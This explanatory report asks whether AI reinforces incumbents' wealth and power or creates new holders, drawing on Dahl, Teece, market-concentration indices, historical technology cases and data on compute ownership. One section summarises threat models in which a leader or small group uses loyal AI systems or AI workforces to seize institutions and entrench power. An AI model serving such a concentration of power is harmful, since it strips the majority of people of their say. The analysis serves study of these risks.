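# Does AI strengthen existing concentrations of wealth and power, or create new ones?

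## What would count as an add-on, and what as a new source?

Building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) takes specialised chips, very large data centres, scarce engineers and a lot of money, and relatively few companies, investors and governments control most of these. People have long disagreed about who gains from that control. AI may mostly add to existing wealth and power. It may also bring wealth or power to people who had neither, or give someone a kind of power that owning a factory, bank or newspaper never did.

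The dispute has reached general politics. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcomed the American debate over data centres but worried that it obscures the larger issue of concentrated power in AI companies. Angelo (2026), writing in Fortune, compared the AI industry with the corporate giants of the Gilded Age and reported that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is himself uncomfortable with the concentration of power in the field. People who share this worry can still disagree about whether the power is going to those who already had it or to newcomers.

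AI is an *add-on* when it increases the wealth or power of those who already had it, through assets and methods they already used. It is a *new source* when control of it gives wealth or power to people who lacked it, or gives anyone a kind of power that earlier assets did not. An *incumbent* is a person, company or state that was already rich or powerful before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. An *entrant* became rich or powerful only after that, through AI.

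### Power, wealth and market power

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can impose his will even when others resist, "regardless of the basis on which this probability rests". Someone who gets his way through money, arms, office or software has power in the same sense, so AI can count as another basis of power without any change to the definition.

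In 1957 the American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, made the idea measurable. A's power over B is the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not have done anyway. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, though every driver complies. A policeman who turns the traffic left does have it. Dahl wrote the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

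M = p₁ − p₂

where p₁ is the chance that B acts in a given way if A intervenes, and p₂ the chance if A does not. Suppose the Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the President, and with probability 0.1 without one. The President's power in that matter is 0.3. The subtraction is a good discipline for claims about AI companies too: a firm that "persuades" a government to do what it was about to do has shown no power.

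Dahl also distinguished the base of power (the resources an actor could use) from its means (the threats, promises and acts by which he uses them) and its scope (which of B's actions he can affect). A base is inert until somebody exploits it. Most available figures about AI describe bases, such as chips owned, market share or the size of a fortune. Inferring power from them takes a further step, and Dahl doubted that anyone could put the results on one scale. He could get ten students to come to a Friday examination almost without fail, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He saw no valid way to say which of them had more power. Any single index of AI power has the same problem.

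Wealth, then, is a base. It is what a person or company owns, less what it owes. Market power is the ability to dictate the terms of exchange because customers or suppliers have nowhere better to go. Political power is the ability to make or block decisions that bind a whole population. Weber used the example of a big bank to distinguish the last two. A bank that can force other banks into a cartel has an economic hold over them, but it has no authority over them until its managers can give them orders and expect obedience whatever the orders contain. He added that the transitions are gradual, with many steps between indebtedness and debt slavery.

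One kind of concentration can lead to another. The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recounts Luigi Zingales's argument that market power gives a firm the means and motive to seek political power, which then protects its market. But this doesn't always happen, and evidence about one kind of concentration is only weak evidence about the others. An AI billionaire may have no influence over laws, and an interior ministry may gain a powerful surveillance system without making any money from it.

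### The layers of AI supply, and how to measure concentration

AI reaches its users through a chain of markets, or layers of supply. The chain starts with refined minerals, such as gallium, and the electricity that every later layer needs. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Chip factories, above all those of Taiwan's TSMC, make processors and memory and package them into AI chips, most of which Nvidia designs. The chips go into data centres, whose processing power is called *compute*. The companies with very large fleets of data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) are known as *hyperscalers*. Developers use compute to train *foundation models*, which are large models trained on broad data and used as the basis for many products. Some of these are *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. The last layer is *distribution*,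 meaning the phones, browsers, office software and cloud marketplaces through which people meet AI. Some companies work at several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, owns data centres, trains models and controls a widely used browser. A firm can also have power over every later layer if it controls an input that those layers require and nobody else can supply.

Economists usually measure how concentrated a layer is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares:

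HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three firms hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market, the squares of their shares are 2,500, 900 and 400, which add up to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 3,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 2.6. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many small firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a merger of the two smaller firms would raise the index by 1,200, to 5,000.

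The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the rules American agencies use to judge mergers, classes a market as "highly concentrated" if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. A market of five equal firms scores 2,000, which is over the threshold, while one of six scores 1,667. The threshold is partly a matter of policy. It was 1,800 from 1982 until 2010, when the agencies raised it to 2,500, and they returned it to 1,800 in 2023. A market that stayed at 2,000 throughout would therefore have left the "highly concentrated" class in 2010 and rejoined it in 2023.

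On this scale, AI's scores vary widely between layers. Akimitsu's figures for July 2026 put the use of leading models near 1,150 and cloud services at 1,410, both under the American mark, while advanced chip packaging scores 8,100 and the most advanced chip-printing machines score 10,000. The figure for model use is a rough proxy because it comes from a single platform that routes users' requests to different providers. The development of leading models scores around 500 when counted by company but over 5,000 when counted by country, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. A high score does not by itself prove market power, since a firm may hold a large share simply by being better.

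### Who holds the power, and by what means

Whether AI is an add-on or a new source depends on whether incumbents or entrants end up with the power, and whether they hold it by familiar or new means. The two answers can vary independently, which gives four cases. The table is this report's own and not an established classification.

| | By familiar means | By new means |
|---|---|---|
| **An incumbent gains** | *Add-on.* A large cloud company rents out AI chips alongside its other servers. | *New source.* A head of state replaces officers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone. |
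| **An entrant gains** | *New source.* The founders of a young AI company grow rich on its shares. | *New source.* A small AI developer uses an automated workforce to take over public institutions. |

Only one of the four cells is an add-on, so the label "new source" covers very different cases. When founders grow rich on shares, only the individuals are new, since business has produced such people for centuries. A ruler who no longer needs officials would be new in the history of government. The cases in the left-hand column already exist, while those in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

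One way to test whether a means of power is new is to take a description of somebody's power and replace AI with oil, railways or electricity. If the description stays true, the means is familiar. China put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. This gives China real leverage over the AI industry, but any state that controls a scarce material has the same kind of leverage, and Akimitsu traces the theory of it to a 1945 book. Owning most of the world's AI chips would also be a familiar means, however large the share.

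The test fails for power that no longer depends on other people. Oil wealth never removed the need for soldiers or clerks, but AI could. Weber observed that ruling many people normally requires a staff to carry out commands, and that material interest alone ties such a staff to its chief only loosely. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by the AI governance researchers Stead and Hobbs, builds on the same point. Heads of state have had to keep the support of generals, intelligence services and senior officials, and company leaders that of boards and executives. AI systems that do these people's work could let a leader carry out his will directly, which the paper calls "unitary leadership". It uses "human redundancy" for the parallel loss of influence among ordinary people, whose labour, military service and cooperation have given them a claim on those in power.

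The same two authors define *extreme AI-driven power concentration* as a scenario in which AI lets one actor or a small group acquire enough power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe, to severely disempower a majority of people. The resulting order must also entrench itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A case must meet all three conditions (acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment), which is a far higher bar than the one for a new source. For example, a company could gain an unprecedented kind of power through AI and still lose it to a rival or a regulator within five years.

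Some cases are hard to classify. Angelo gives the example of 18 November 1883, when railway companies in the United States and Canada created four time zones and many clocks struck noon twice. Railways were a familiar kind of asset, yet these private companies had changed the public's clocks. Enough of an old kind of power can have effects that look like those of a new kind, and reasonable people will classify some AI examples differently too.

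### Concentration and turnover

*Turnover* is change in who holds the top positions, as distinct from change in how much the top holds. Either can happen without the other, so a stream of newcomers does not necessarily show that power is spreading out. In the three-firm market above, if the shares move from 50, 30 and 20 to 60, 25 and 15 and every firm keeps its rank, the index rises from 3,800 to 4,450 without any turnover. If instead a newcomer takes 50 per cent, the old leader falls to 30, the second firm falls to 20 and the third closes, then every position has changed hands but the index is still 3,800, because it depends only on the sizes of the shares. Economists call a market *contestable* when rivals can displace its leaders, however few the leaders are.

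Private wealth behaves similarly. The economist Matthieu Gomez (2016) pointed out in *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality* that fewer than a tenth of the households on the 1983 Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans were still there in 2017, while the top 400's share of national wealth rose. He split the rise into two parts. Fortunes already on the list grew faster than the economy, which added about 1.9 per cent a year to the group's share. New members replacing old ones added about 2.3 per cent a year.

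It may seem odd that replacement adds anything. The list has a fixed number of places. When a newcomer's fortune shoots past the threshold, he pushes out somebody whose wealth lies close to it, and the group's total rises by the difference. When a member loses heavily, a person at the threshold takes his place, and the group is spared the rest of his loss. In the simplest version of Gomez's model the yearly contribution is

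½ (ζ − 1) ν²

where ν is the volatility of individual fortunes and ζ is a number that falls as wealth at the top grows more unequal. With his estimates (ν of 27 per cent, ζ of 1.5) the formula gives roughly 2 per cent a year, close to what he measured. A technology that scatters fortunes more widely raises ν, and so brings more turnover and more concentration together. Gomez found that households entering the top tended to innovate more than those they displaced. He also found the effect weakening, from 3.2 per cent a year in the 1980s to 1.5 per cent in the 2010s, partly because the top had pulled so far ahead that fewer people could reach it. The published version, Gomez (2023), in *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares*, counts deaths and population growth separately and attributes half of the recent rise to people entering and leaving the top group as fortunes change rank.

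How concentrated wealth is has to be measured separately from who holds it. New AI billionaires are not evidence that wealth is spreading out, and a rising share at the top could reflect their gains rather than those of people who were already rich.

### Why November 2022

Deciding who was "already" powerful requires a baseline date, and the choice affects the answer. With a baseline of 2025, OpenAI would count as an incumbent and its later gains as an add-on, while a baseline of 2005 would make fortunes from smartphones, social media and cloud computing count as part of the AI era. The release of ChatGPT is the best single baseline because it brought conversational AI to a mass public and preceded the surge in investment. It works less well for states, whose power changes slowly, and for earlier uses of AI in advertising and search, which had been making money for years.

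Nvidia is the hardest case to classify. It was founded in 1993 and became known for its video game graphics chips. By 2022 it already led in chips for AI research and was an established company, though not a dominant one in the wider economy. In the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs, its chips accounted for 83 per cent of the world's AI chip market by value. Nvidia is an add-on by the definitions above, because it is an incumbent that has grown by selling chips, but most of its present weight in the economy came with the AI boom. It makes sense to keep the label and report the size of the gain beside it.

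OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, but both count as entrants because the test is when a company became rich or powerful, not when it was founded. Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI before the release of ChatGPT, so part of what OpenAI gains belongs to an incumbent. xAI was founded in 2023 by Elon Musk, who was already among the richest people alive. It is therefore an entrant in a study of markets, but its owner is an incumbent in a study of personal wealth.

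### Three views

Some think AI strengthens incumbents. The economist Paul Krugman argues in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026) that it is arriving in an American economy where a handful of billionaires already hold enormous wealth and political influence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, regards AI as fundamentally about the concentration of power in Big Tech. Others think AI creates new power. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes how automation could cut the value of human labour and let small groups with large AI workforces seize institutions or make them obsolete. Those who think AI disperses power can point to *Power to the people*, in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy observes that new technologies usually pass from governments through corporations to individuals, whereas language models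 have brought disproportionate benefit to ordinary people first.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things. Karpathy writes about who benefits from using AI, the AI Now Institute about who controls it, and 80,000 Hours about what might happen once it can replace most workers. Dahl's definition also limits the hopeful view, because it implies that a greater ability to refuse an employer, a supplier or a government would show that power had spread. A tool that everyone has lets each person do more, but it may not make anyone better able to refuse them.

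## What happened to the powerful when earlier technologies arrived?

Some new technologies ruined the companies that led the old ones, while others made them richer, so people can cite precedents whether they expect AI to unseat incumbents or strengthen them. Economists and management scholars have tried since the 1980s to explain the difference. They mostly attribute it to what a seller needs besides the invention itself, and to who already owns those things.

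### Inventors and the owners of everything else

In 1973 EMI, a British maker of records and electronics, began selling the computerised axial tomography (CAT) scanner in the United States. The scanner produced cross-sectional pictures of the body and was the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. Its inventor, the EMI engineer Godfrey Hounsfield, shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1979. By then EMI had lost the lead, and it soon left the business. General Electric, which began taking orders for a rival machine only in 1976, overtook all its competitors and later bought what remained of EMI's scanner operation.

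In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 paper, the economist Teece used EMI's CT scanner to explain why inventors so often fail to profit from their inventions. Part of the reason is that some inventions are easy to copy. The recipe for Coca-Cola syrup is easy to protect, but a mathematical procedure is almost impossible to protect once people have seen it. EMI had patents, but competitors could take a scanner apart and reproduce its essential features.

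The other part is what Teece called a *complementary asset*, meaning anything besides the invention that a seller needs to profit from it, such as factories, data or a sales network. Some of these assets are generic. A company with a new running shoe can hire ordinary manufacturing capacity from many suppliers. Others are specialised, and few firms have them. Hospitals that bought a scanner needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide, whereas GE already sold medical equipment and had a reputation for looking after it.

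Teece combines ease of copying with control of complementary assets to predict who profits. If copying is hard, the inventor profits, because he has time to build or buy whatever else he needs, or can license the invention. If copying is easy and the complementary assets are specialised and scarce, their owners profit, and could take everything if they had an airtight monopoly over those assets. If copying is easy and the assets are generic, nobody has much protection. Dow Chemical began making rigid polyurethane foam in the 1960s and soon faced many small imitators with lower costs.

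In the early years of an industry, firms compete over what the product should look like, and they make too few units for big factories or sales networks to help much. Once one design wins, as the Model T did in cars, firms compete on price and volume instead, and the owners of specialised assets gain the advantage. So a newcomer's early success is weak evidence about who will profit in the end.

Inventors of general-purpose technologies usually capture a small share of the value, whatever they do. These technologies are used in many industries, keep improving and make further inventions easier. *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018) cites an estimate that one of them, the railways, saved Britain between 7 and 11 per cent of its national income in 1865, a benefit spread far too widely for the pioneers to collect. Teece wrote that pioneers typically get only a tiny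 fraction of the value, and he thought AI might become a general-purpose technology. If it does, most of the money may go to people who use AI well or own something its users need, and less to the people who build it.

### Skills that survive and skills that do not

In the same year as Teece's paper, the management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson proposed a different explanation, based on companies' skills. Some major technological changes build on the skills of established firms and tend to strengthen those firms. Others make those skills worthless and let newcomers in. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, they tested the idea on airlines, cement and minicomputers, and the results supported it, although airlines had no skill-destroying change to test.

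The two theories can conflict, because a new technology may make a company's engineering skills obsolete but its sales force more valuable. In *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, Rothaermel and Hill (2005) examined four technologies that made established firms' technical skills obsolete, following each industry for 26 years. The technologies differed in what a newcomer needed to reach customers.

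| Industry and new technology | What newcomers needed to sell it | Predicted effect on incumbents | Alliances a year after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers: the personal computer | Generic: shops and resellers | Decline | 5 |
| Steel: the electric arc furnace | Generic: independent steel dealers | Decline | 6 |
| Drugs: biotechnology | Specialised: clinical trials, large sales forces | Improvement | 78 |
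| Telephones: mobile networks | Specialised: existing switching networks | Improvement | 53 |

The results broadly supported the predictions. In steel, the new furnaces melted scrap, so small mills didn't need coke ovens or blast furnaces, and they could sell through existing dealers. They went from nothing to half of American steel sales in about thirty years, and many of the old companies went bankrupt. In drugs, the start-up Genentech developed genetically engineered insulin, but the established company Eli Lilly took it through clinical trials and sold it from 1982. Both companies gained because Genentech needed Lilly. The number of alliances in the table shows how common such bargains were in each industry.

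Four industries are a small sample, and Rothaermel and Hill sorted the assets into generic and specialised when they already knew how the industries had turned out. Sorting them in advance is harder, as the personal computer shows.

### The personal computer and the smartphone

Before 1981 a few large companies made most of the important parts of their computers, wrote the software and sold the machines through their own salesmen. IBM, one of these companies, introduced the personal computer that became the standard. Teece, writing a few years later, considered it a classic success. IBM had shipped more than 500,000 of them by the end of 1984, and he thought it might have eclipsed Apple for good.

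Twenty years on, Rothaermel and Hill put IBM among the losers, alongside DEC and Wang, and named Compaq, Intel and Microsoft among the winners. IBM had used parts that anyone could buy, which helped it get to market quickly but helped its imitators just as much. It had also contracted with Microsoft for the operating system, the basic software that other programs need to run, and this turned out to be the scarce asset. Operating systems for personal computers appeared in the early 1980s, and only a decade later Microsoft's Windows had about 90 per cent of the market, according to *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2025). Microsoft had hardly mattered when the technology arrived, yet it owned the decisive complementary asset. In the terms used for AI, this was a new source of wealth by familiar means, and it left the market highly concentrated.

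The smartphone had a different outcome. It forced phone makers to redesign their production completely, and *The Other Disruption* (2017) argues that only newer entrants such as Samsung, which were not locked into an existing way of making phones, could seriously challenge Apple's iPhone. This fits Tushman and Anderson's theory well. But Samsung was a newcomer only by the standards of the phone industry. It was already a very large company, as were Apple and Google, which ended up controlling the two operating systems that smartphones use. The smartphone brought dramatic turnover within the phone industry, but it gave more power to companies that already had plenty, so for the economy as a whole it was much closer to an add-on. Claims that AI is "disrupting" an industry have the same ambiguity, because the firm that takes over may be new to that industry but have long been powerful elsewhere.

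### Computers in city hall

A newcomer to a market can bypass an incumbent by selling directly to customers, but it is much harder to bypass the people in charge of an organisation, because they usually decide what technology to buy and who may use it. The best early evidence on this comes from American local government in the 1970s. Reformers hoped computers would make cities more businesslike, and some scholars expected technical experts to end up in charge.

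Kraemer and Dutton (1979), in *The Interests Served by Technological Reform*, tested five predictions about who would gain influence from computing:

- professional managers;
- technical experts, such as planners trained in statistics and modelling;
- elected politicians;
- all of these groups together;
- whoever already controlled the particular city, which they called "reinforcement".

The study used data collected in 1976 from 42 cities with more than 50,000 people. All the cities had computers, and the researchers chose cities that differed in how advanced their systems were and how those systems were organised. Officials filled in questionnaires, and investigators spent an average of three person-weeks in each city, interviewing people and reading records. The investigators, normally two per city, then judged whether computing had raised, lowered or left unchanged the influence of each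 kind of official.

Computing had changed at least one official's influence in about four-fifths of the cities. It had increased somebody's influence in 54 per cent and reduced somebody's in 27 per cent. Planners and managers each gained influence in about 27 per cent of cities, mayors in 19 per cent and department heads in 18 per cent. City councils were the exception, gaining influence in only 5 per cent and losing it in 20 per cent.

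Although the gains were widespread, officials in the same city generally did not gain together. Who gained depended on the form of government. Strong mayors tended to gain influence, as did professional managers where the council employed one to run the city. In large, decentralised cities, influence moved away from the top manager towards planners and departments that already had some independence. Kraemer and Dutton concluded that reinforcement fitted the evidence best, by which they meant that computing tended to widen existing inequalities of influence rather than just preserve them.

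Danziger, Dutton, Kling and Kraemer developed the argument in a 1982 book, and later research supported it. In *Information Technology and Administrative Reform*, Kraemer and King (2003) drew on that book and other studies to report the same pattern under each form of city government, and argued that neither desktop computers nor government websites had changed it. In their view, the leaders who choose the systems mostly use them to get better information, control resources and justify decisions they have already made, whereas reformers had assumed that leaders want their organisations to change. Systems that would have required agencies to give up some independence tended to fail. In the 1970s, for example, several governments spent heavily on computers to coordinate local social services, but the projects failed because the agencies saw no benefit to themselves.

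The study has weaknesses. The investigators visited each city at one point in time, so their ratings of change rest on interviews and judgement. Computers were also a minor tool, and any given kind of official made general use of the data banks on residents and the local economy in only about a tenth of the cities. Kraemer and Dutton looked only at influence within city hall, not at city hall's power over residents. On that subject, Kling and Kraemer judged in *The Political Character of Computing Developments* (1981) that the systems seemed designed to expand top administrators' choices more than citizens'.

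Reinforcement is the strongest historical argument that AI will be an add-on inside governments and companies. The argument concerns tools that help officials do their jobs. A computer in 1976 could give a mayor better figures, but the mayor still needed the staff, so the study offers little evidence about a machine that could replace them.

### Two forecasts for generative AI

*Old Moats for New Models*, a 2024 paper by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, applied Teece's theory to generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. It started with how easily competitors can copy the technology. Patents give little protection. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, and described it in a public paper in 2017. Secrecy about data and trained models protects developers, as does the craft knowledge that engineers pick up through trial and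 error. Azoulay and his co-authors thought these protections were fairly effective for now but doubted that they would keep competitors out for long.

Secrecy can fail quickly. In March 2023 someone leaked Llama, a language model made by Meta, about a week after the company began taking requests for access. Within a month outside developers had produced several improved versions. By the end of the year, 30 per cent of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were based on Llama or its direct descendants. Yet customers kept flocking to the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so being able to copy a model was evidently not enough to compete with its owner.

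The reason, on this account, is that a developer needs six complementary assets. The first is a computing system for training. Meta's plan to have 350,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2024 implied spending about $10 billion on the chips alone. The others are the capacity to run finished models for many users, safety and governance systems, benchmarks for measuring performance, non-public training data, and user feedback that improves the model and so attracts more users. The authors were unsure how strong this last effect would be. They expected large incumbents to tightly control at least some of these assets, leaving newcomers to build applications on other companies' models, much as app developers work on terms set by Apple and Google.

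Their main hope for avoiding this was that another giant, a "rogue" technology company, might give its models away. It might do so because outsiders would improve them, because it made its money elsewhere, or because openness attracted talented researchers. Meta was the obvious candidate, but Azoulay and colleagues doubted that they could rely on it. Google's Android was nominally open too, yet few rivals to it appeared. Google later tightened its control over parts of Android, and Meta could do the same with its models.

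In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute recalled that at the start of 2023 the market had seemed ready for disruption by OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI. Two years later, it wrote, the "bench of key players" had barely changed, and consisted of Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stability AI and Inflection AI were no longer on the list. OpenAI and Anthropic were, but Microsoft was backing OpenAI, and Amazon and Google were backing Anthropic. The institute added that the largest technology companies would benefit from the data centre boom even if AI itself disappointed.

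Both forecasts look half right in December 2026. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the prediction of a market with few leaders has held up. The prediction that incumbents would confine newcomers to applications has failed for the two most important newcomers, OpenAI and Anthropic. However, Azoulay and his co-authors already counted both among the leading firms, and allowed that new entrants might end up on top if the decisive assets were ones nobody had yet identified. Their forecast may still be right about companies that try to enter now. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese developers, so the openness that people hoped Meta would provide has come largely from other companies.

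AI Now was right that the successful challengers depended on larger companies for money and computing power. But three of the six companies on its own list (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) are new entrants, which undercuts its claim that little had changed. A backer can have great influence over a young company without owning most of the company it becomes.

Teece's theory can account for this better than either forecast suggests. He advised inventors to rely on contracts when their inventions are hard to copy and several suppliers compete to provide the other things they need. Secrecy and craft knowledge gave OpenAI and Anthropic some protection from copying. Microsoft, Amazon and Google competed to rent out computers, so no single supplier could shut both companies out. The closest precedent in the four industries above is biotechnology, where newcomers with new skills made deals with incumbents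 who had what they lacked. But even successful newcomers could still lose their independence. In 2009 the established drug company Hoffmann-La Roche acquired Genentech, a pioneer that had grown into the second-largest biotechnology company.

### From many firms to a few

New industries often begin with a rush of small companies and end with a few large ones. Companies poured into American carmaking for about two decades, then many of them left, and by around the Second World War a few large firms dominated the industry. Beraja and Buera built a mathematical model of this process, in which small firms enter with high costs and each has some chance of an innovation that lets it produce cheaply on a large scale. As some firms succeed, the prospects of the rest get worse and they gradually give up, until only large firms remain.

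The model also shows why a firm might enter a market in which it loses money. When no other small firms are left, the value of entering is

J = (π + λV) / (r + λ)

where π is the yearly profit while small, λ the yearly rate at which the firm can expect the breakthrough, V the value of being a large firm, and r the discount rate, which reduces the weight of later profits. Take a firm that loses $1 million a year, with λ of 0.1, r of 0.05 and V of $20 million. Entering is worth about $6.7 million despite the losses. If more rivals have already grown large and V is only $8 million, entering is worth minus $1.3 million and the firm should stay out.

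This gives another way to read figures that AI Now took as signs of a bubble, such as OpenAI's $5 billion loss beside its $300 billion valuation. Large losses are normal both in a bubble and when companies are competing to own most of a future market. Which of these explains the losses depends on V, the value of winning, which nobody can observe yet.

Beraja and Buera then looked at 155 digital and AI industries in the United States. In almost all of them, the number of active firms had peaked only recently, which suggests that most of the shakeout is still to come. Large firms in the median industry were 40 times the size of small ones, compared with 33 times in carmaking at its peak. The large number of AI start-ups in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how many will survive. The data also can't show whether the survivors will be incumbents, because they cover only firms funded by venture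 capital and so leave out most of what Google or Microsoft does. In earlier cases the two economists mention, including Windows and Google's search engine, companies that had recently been small came to dominate the market.

Beraja and Buera conclude that governments can often wait to subsidize competitors. If companies enter an industry mainly for the chance to dominate it later, a firm promise to support competitors once the industry becomes too concentrated will encourage entry today, without early subsidies. But they acknowledge that a government may not want to keep that promise if the subsidies needed are very large. It would be even harder to keep if the dominant companies had by then turned their market power into political power, as Zingales fears.

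## Who owns the chips and data centres that AI runs on?

Teece's theory implies that the owners of chips and data centres should profit from AI, because developers need both to train and sell models, and few companies have them. Compute is the largest operating expense of Anthropic, one of the two leading entrants, according to the prospectus it published in October 2026 ahead of its stock market listing (reported in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Both Anthropic and OpenAI have rented nearly all of their compute from larger companies.

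### Five owners

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, the latest quarter in its ownership data, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. All five are incumbents, so established firms increased their share of AI's most expensive input while newer companies that use it, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, became famous.

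Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses revenues and typical prices to estimate how many chips each maker has sold. It converts these estimates into a common unit, the Nvidia H100, by comparing how many basic operations each chip can do per second. One of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Finally, Epoch AI divides the chips among their owners. It assigns Google and Amazon the chips that each designs. For Nvidia's chips, it starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. It splits this among the customers using analysts' estimates, then compares the results with what each customer says it has invested. For 2025, it estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21 per cent of Nvidia's data centre sales, Meta for about 13 per cent, and Amazon and Google for about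 9 per cent each.

Epoch's data leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which understates the hyperscalers' share. Its figure for China omits smuggled chips, but the world total includes them, so this should not change the hyperscalers' share. Epoch also credits companies with some data centres that outside investors partly own. In a shorter announcement, Epoch put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from around 60 per cent, so the rise is more certain than the exact level. The rise may not have continued, as Nvidia reported that in the quarter ending in January 2026 its sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers.

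Ownership of AI computing power is only moderately concentrated on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, even though five companies hold 71 per cent of it. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at about 25 per cent and Meta's at about 10. If the other three companies split the remaining 36 per cent equally, the five would contribute about 1,160 points to the index, and the smaller owners would add little. That is well under the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

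The owners are still spending heavily. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, found that the five hyperscalers and Elon Musk's SpaceX were making capital investments at a rate of $1 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, seven times their rate when ChatGPT came out. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts spending by the five largest American technology companies at $400 billion in 2025, with a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. These totals include spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

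Very few companies could pay for this out of existing profits, which is a large part of why the owners are incumbents. Paying for it is getting hard even for them. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, was minus $42.4 billion in its October 2026 results, according to *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

### Owning, renting and using

Amazon has a group of data centres in Indiana with about 700,000 of its own Trainium2 chips, equivalent to some 470,000 H100s. Amazon owns the chips, but Anthropic rents them and is probably the only major user. Anthropic decides what runs on them until its contract ends, and Amazon then decides who gets them next. Whether this compute is counted as Amazon's or Anthropic's therefore depends on whether the count is by owner or by user.

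Some chips are harder to assign to one company. Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again to its own customers. It also runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for those customers, and counting this as OpenAI's use could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25 per cent.

The figures below are Epoch AI's separate estimates of chip use, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They include research, training and running finished models.

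| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (millions of H100s) | Main owners of that compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | Meta |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 | xAI |

The five developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Their share of the world's working compute depends on how long chips take to get from the seller into a running data centre. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were in operation if the delay is three months, which puts the five developers' share at 38 per cent. If the delay is six months, about 12 million were in operation and the share is 51 per cent.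 Epoch concludes that the five probably used less than half. The estimates for each developer are also rough, and Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

Much of the remaining compute runs businesses that existed long before ChatGPT. Meta and Google use it to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and both companies credit AI with recent growth in their advertising. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta split its compute about equally between this work and advanced AI models. An advertising company that sells more advertisements because it owns more chips is a clear example of an add-on. The rest of the world's compute goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, image and video generation, biology, robotics and other uses.

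### Concentration rises towards the chip factory

Data centre owners buy from much more concentrated industries. Akimitsu scored each layer's concentration on the same index, using figures collected up to July 2026. The last column shows how many equal-sized firms would produce the same score.

| Layer | Largest share | Herfindahl-Hirschman index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
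| Cloud services | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Advanced packaging joins the memory and the processor into a working AI chip. Lithography prints the circuits.

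Economists often warn that a concentration index is uninformative if the market is badly defined. A national figure for supermarkets, for example, may hide plenty of local competition. Akimitsu argues that this objection is weaker here, because each layer is a single step in making an AI chip and manufacturers have no substitute for it. His figure for cloud services is less reliable, because it measures shares of revenue rather than installed compute and covers all cloud services, not just AI. Estimates also vary by source. The OECD cites a 2026 report by Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, that gives the three largest cloud companies 74 per cent of the market in 2023. Akimitsu's figure for 2025 is 63 per cent, but the two figures may not measure the same market, so the difference does not show that the market has opened up.

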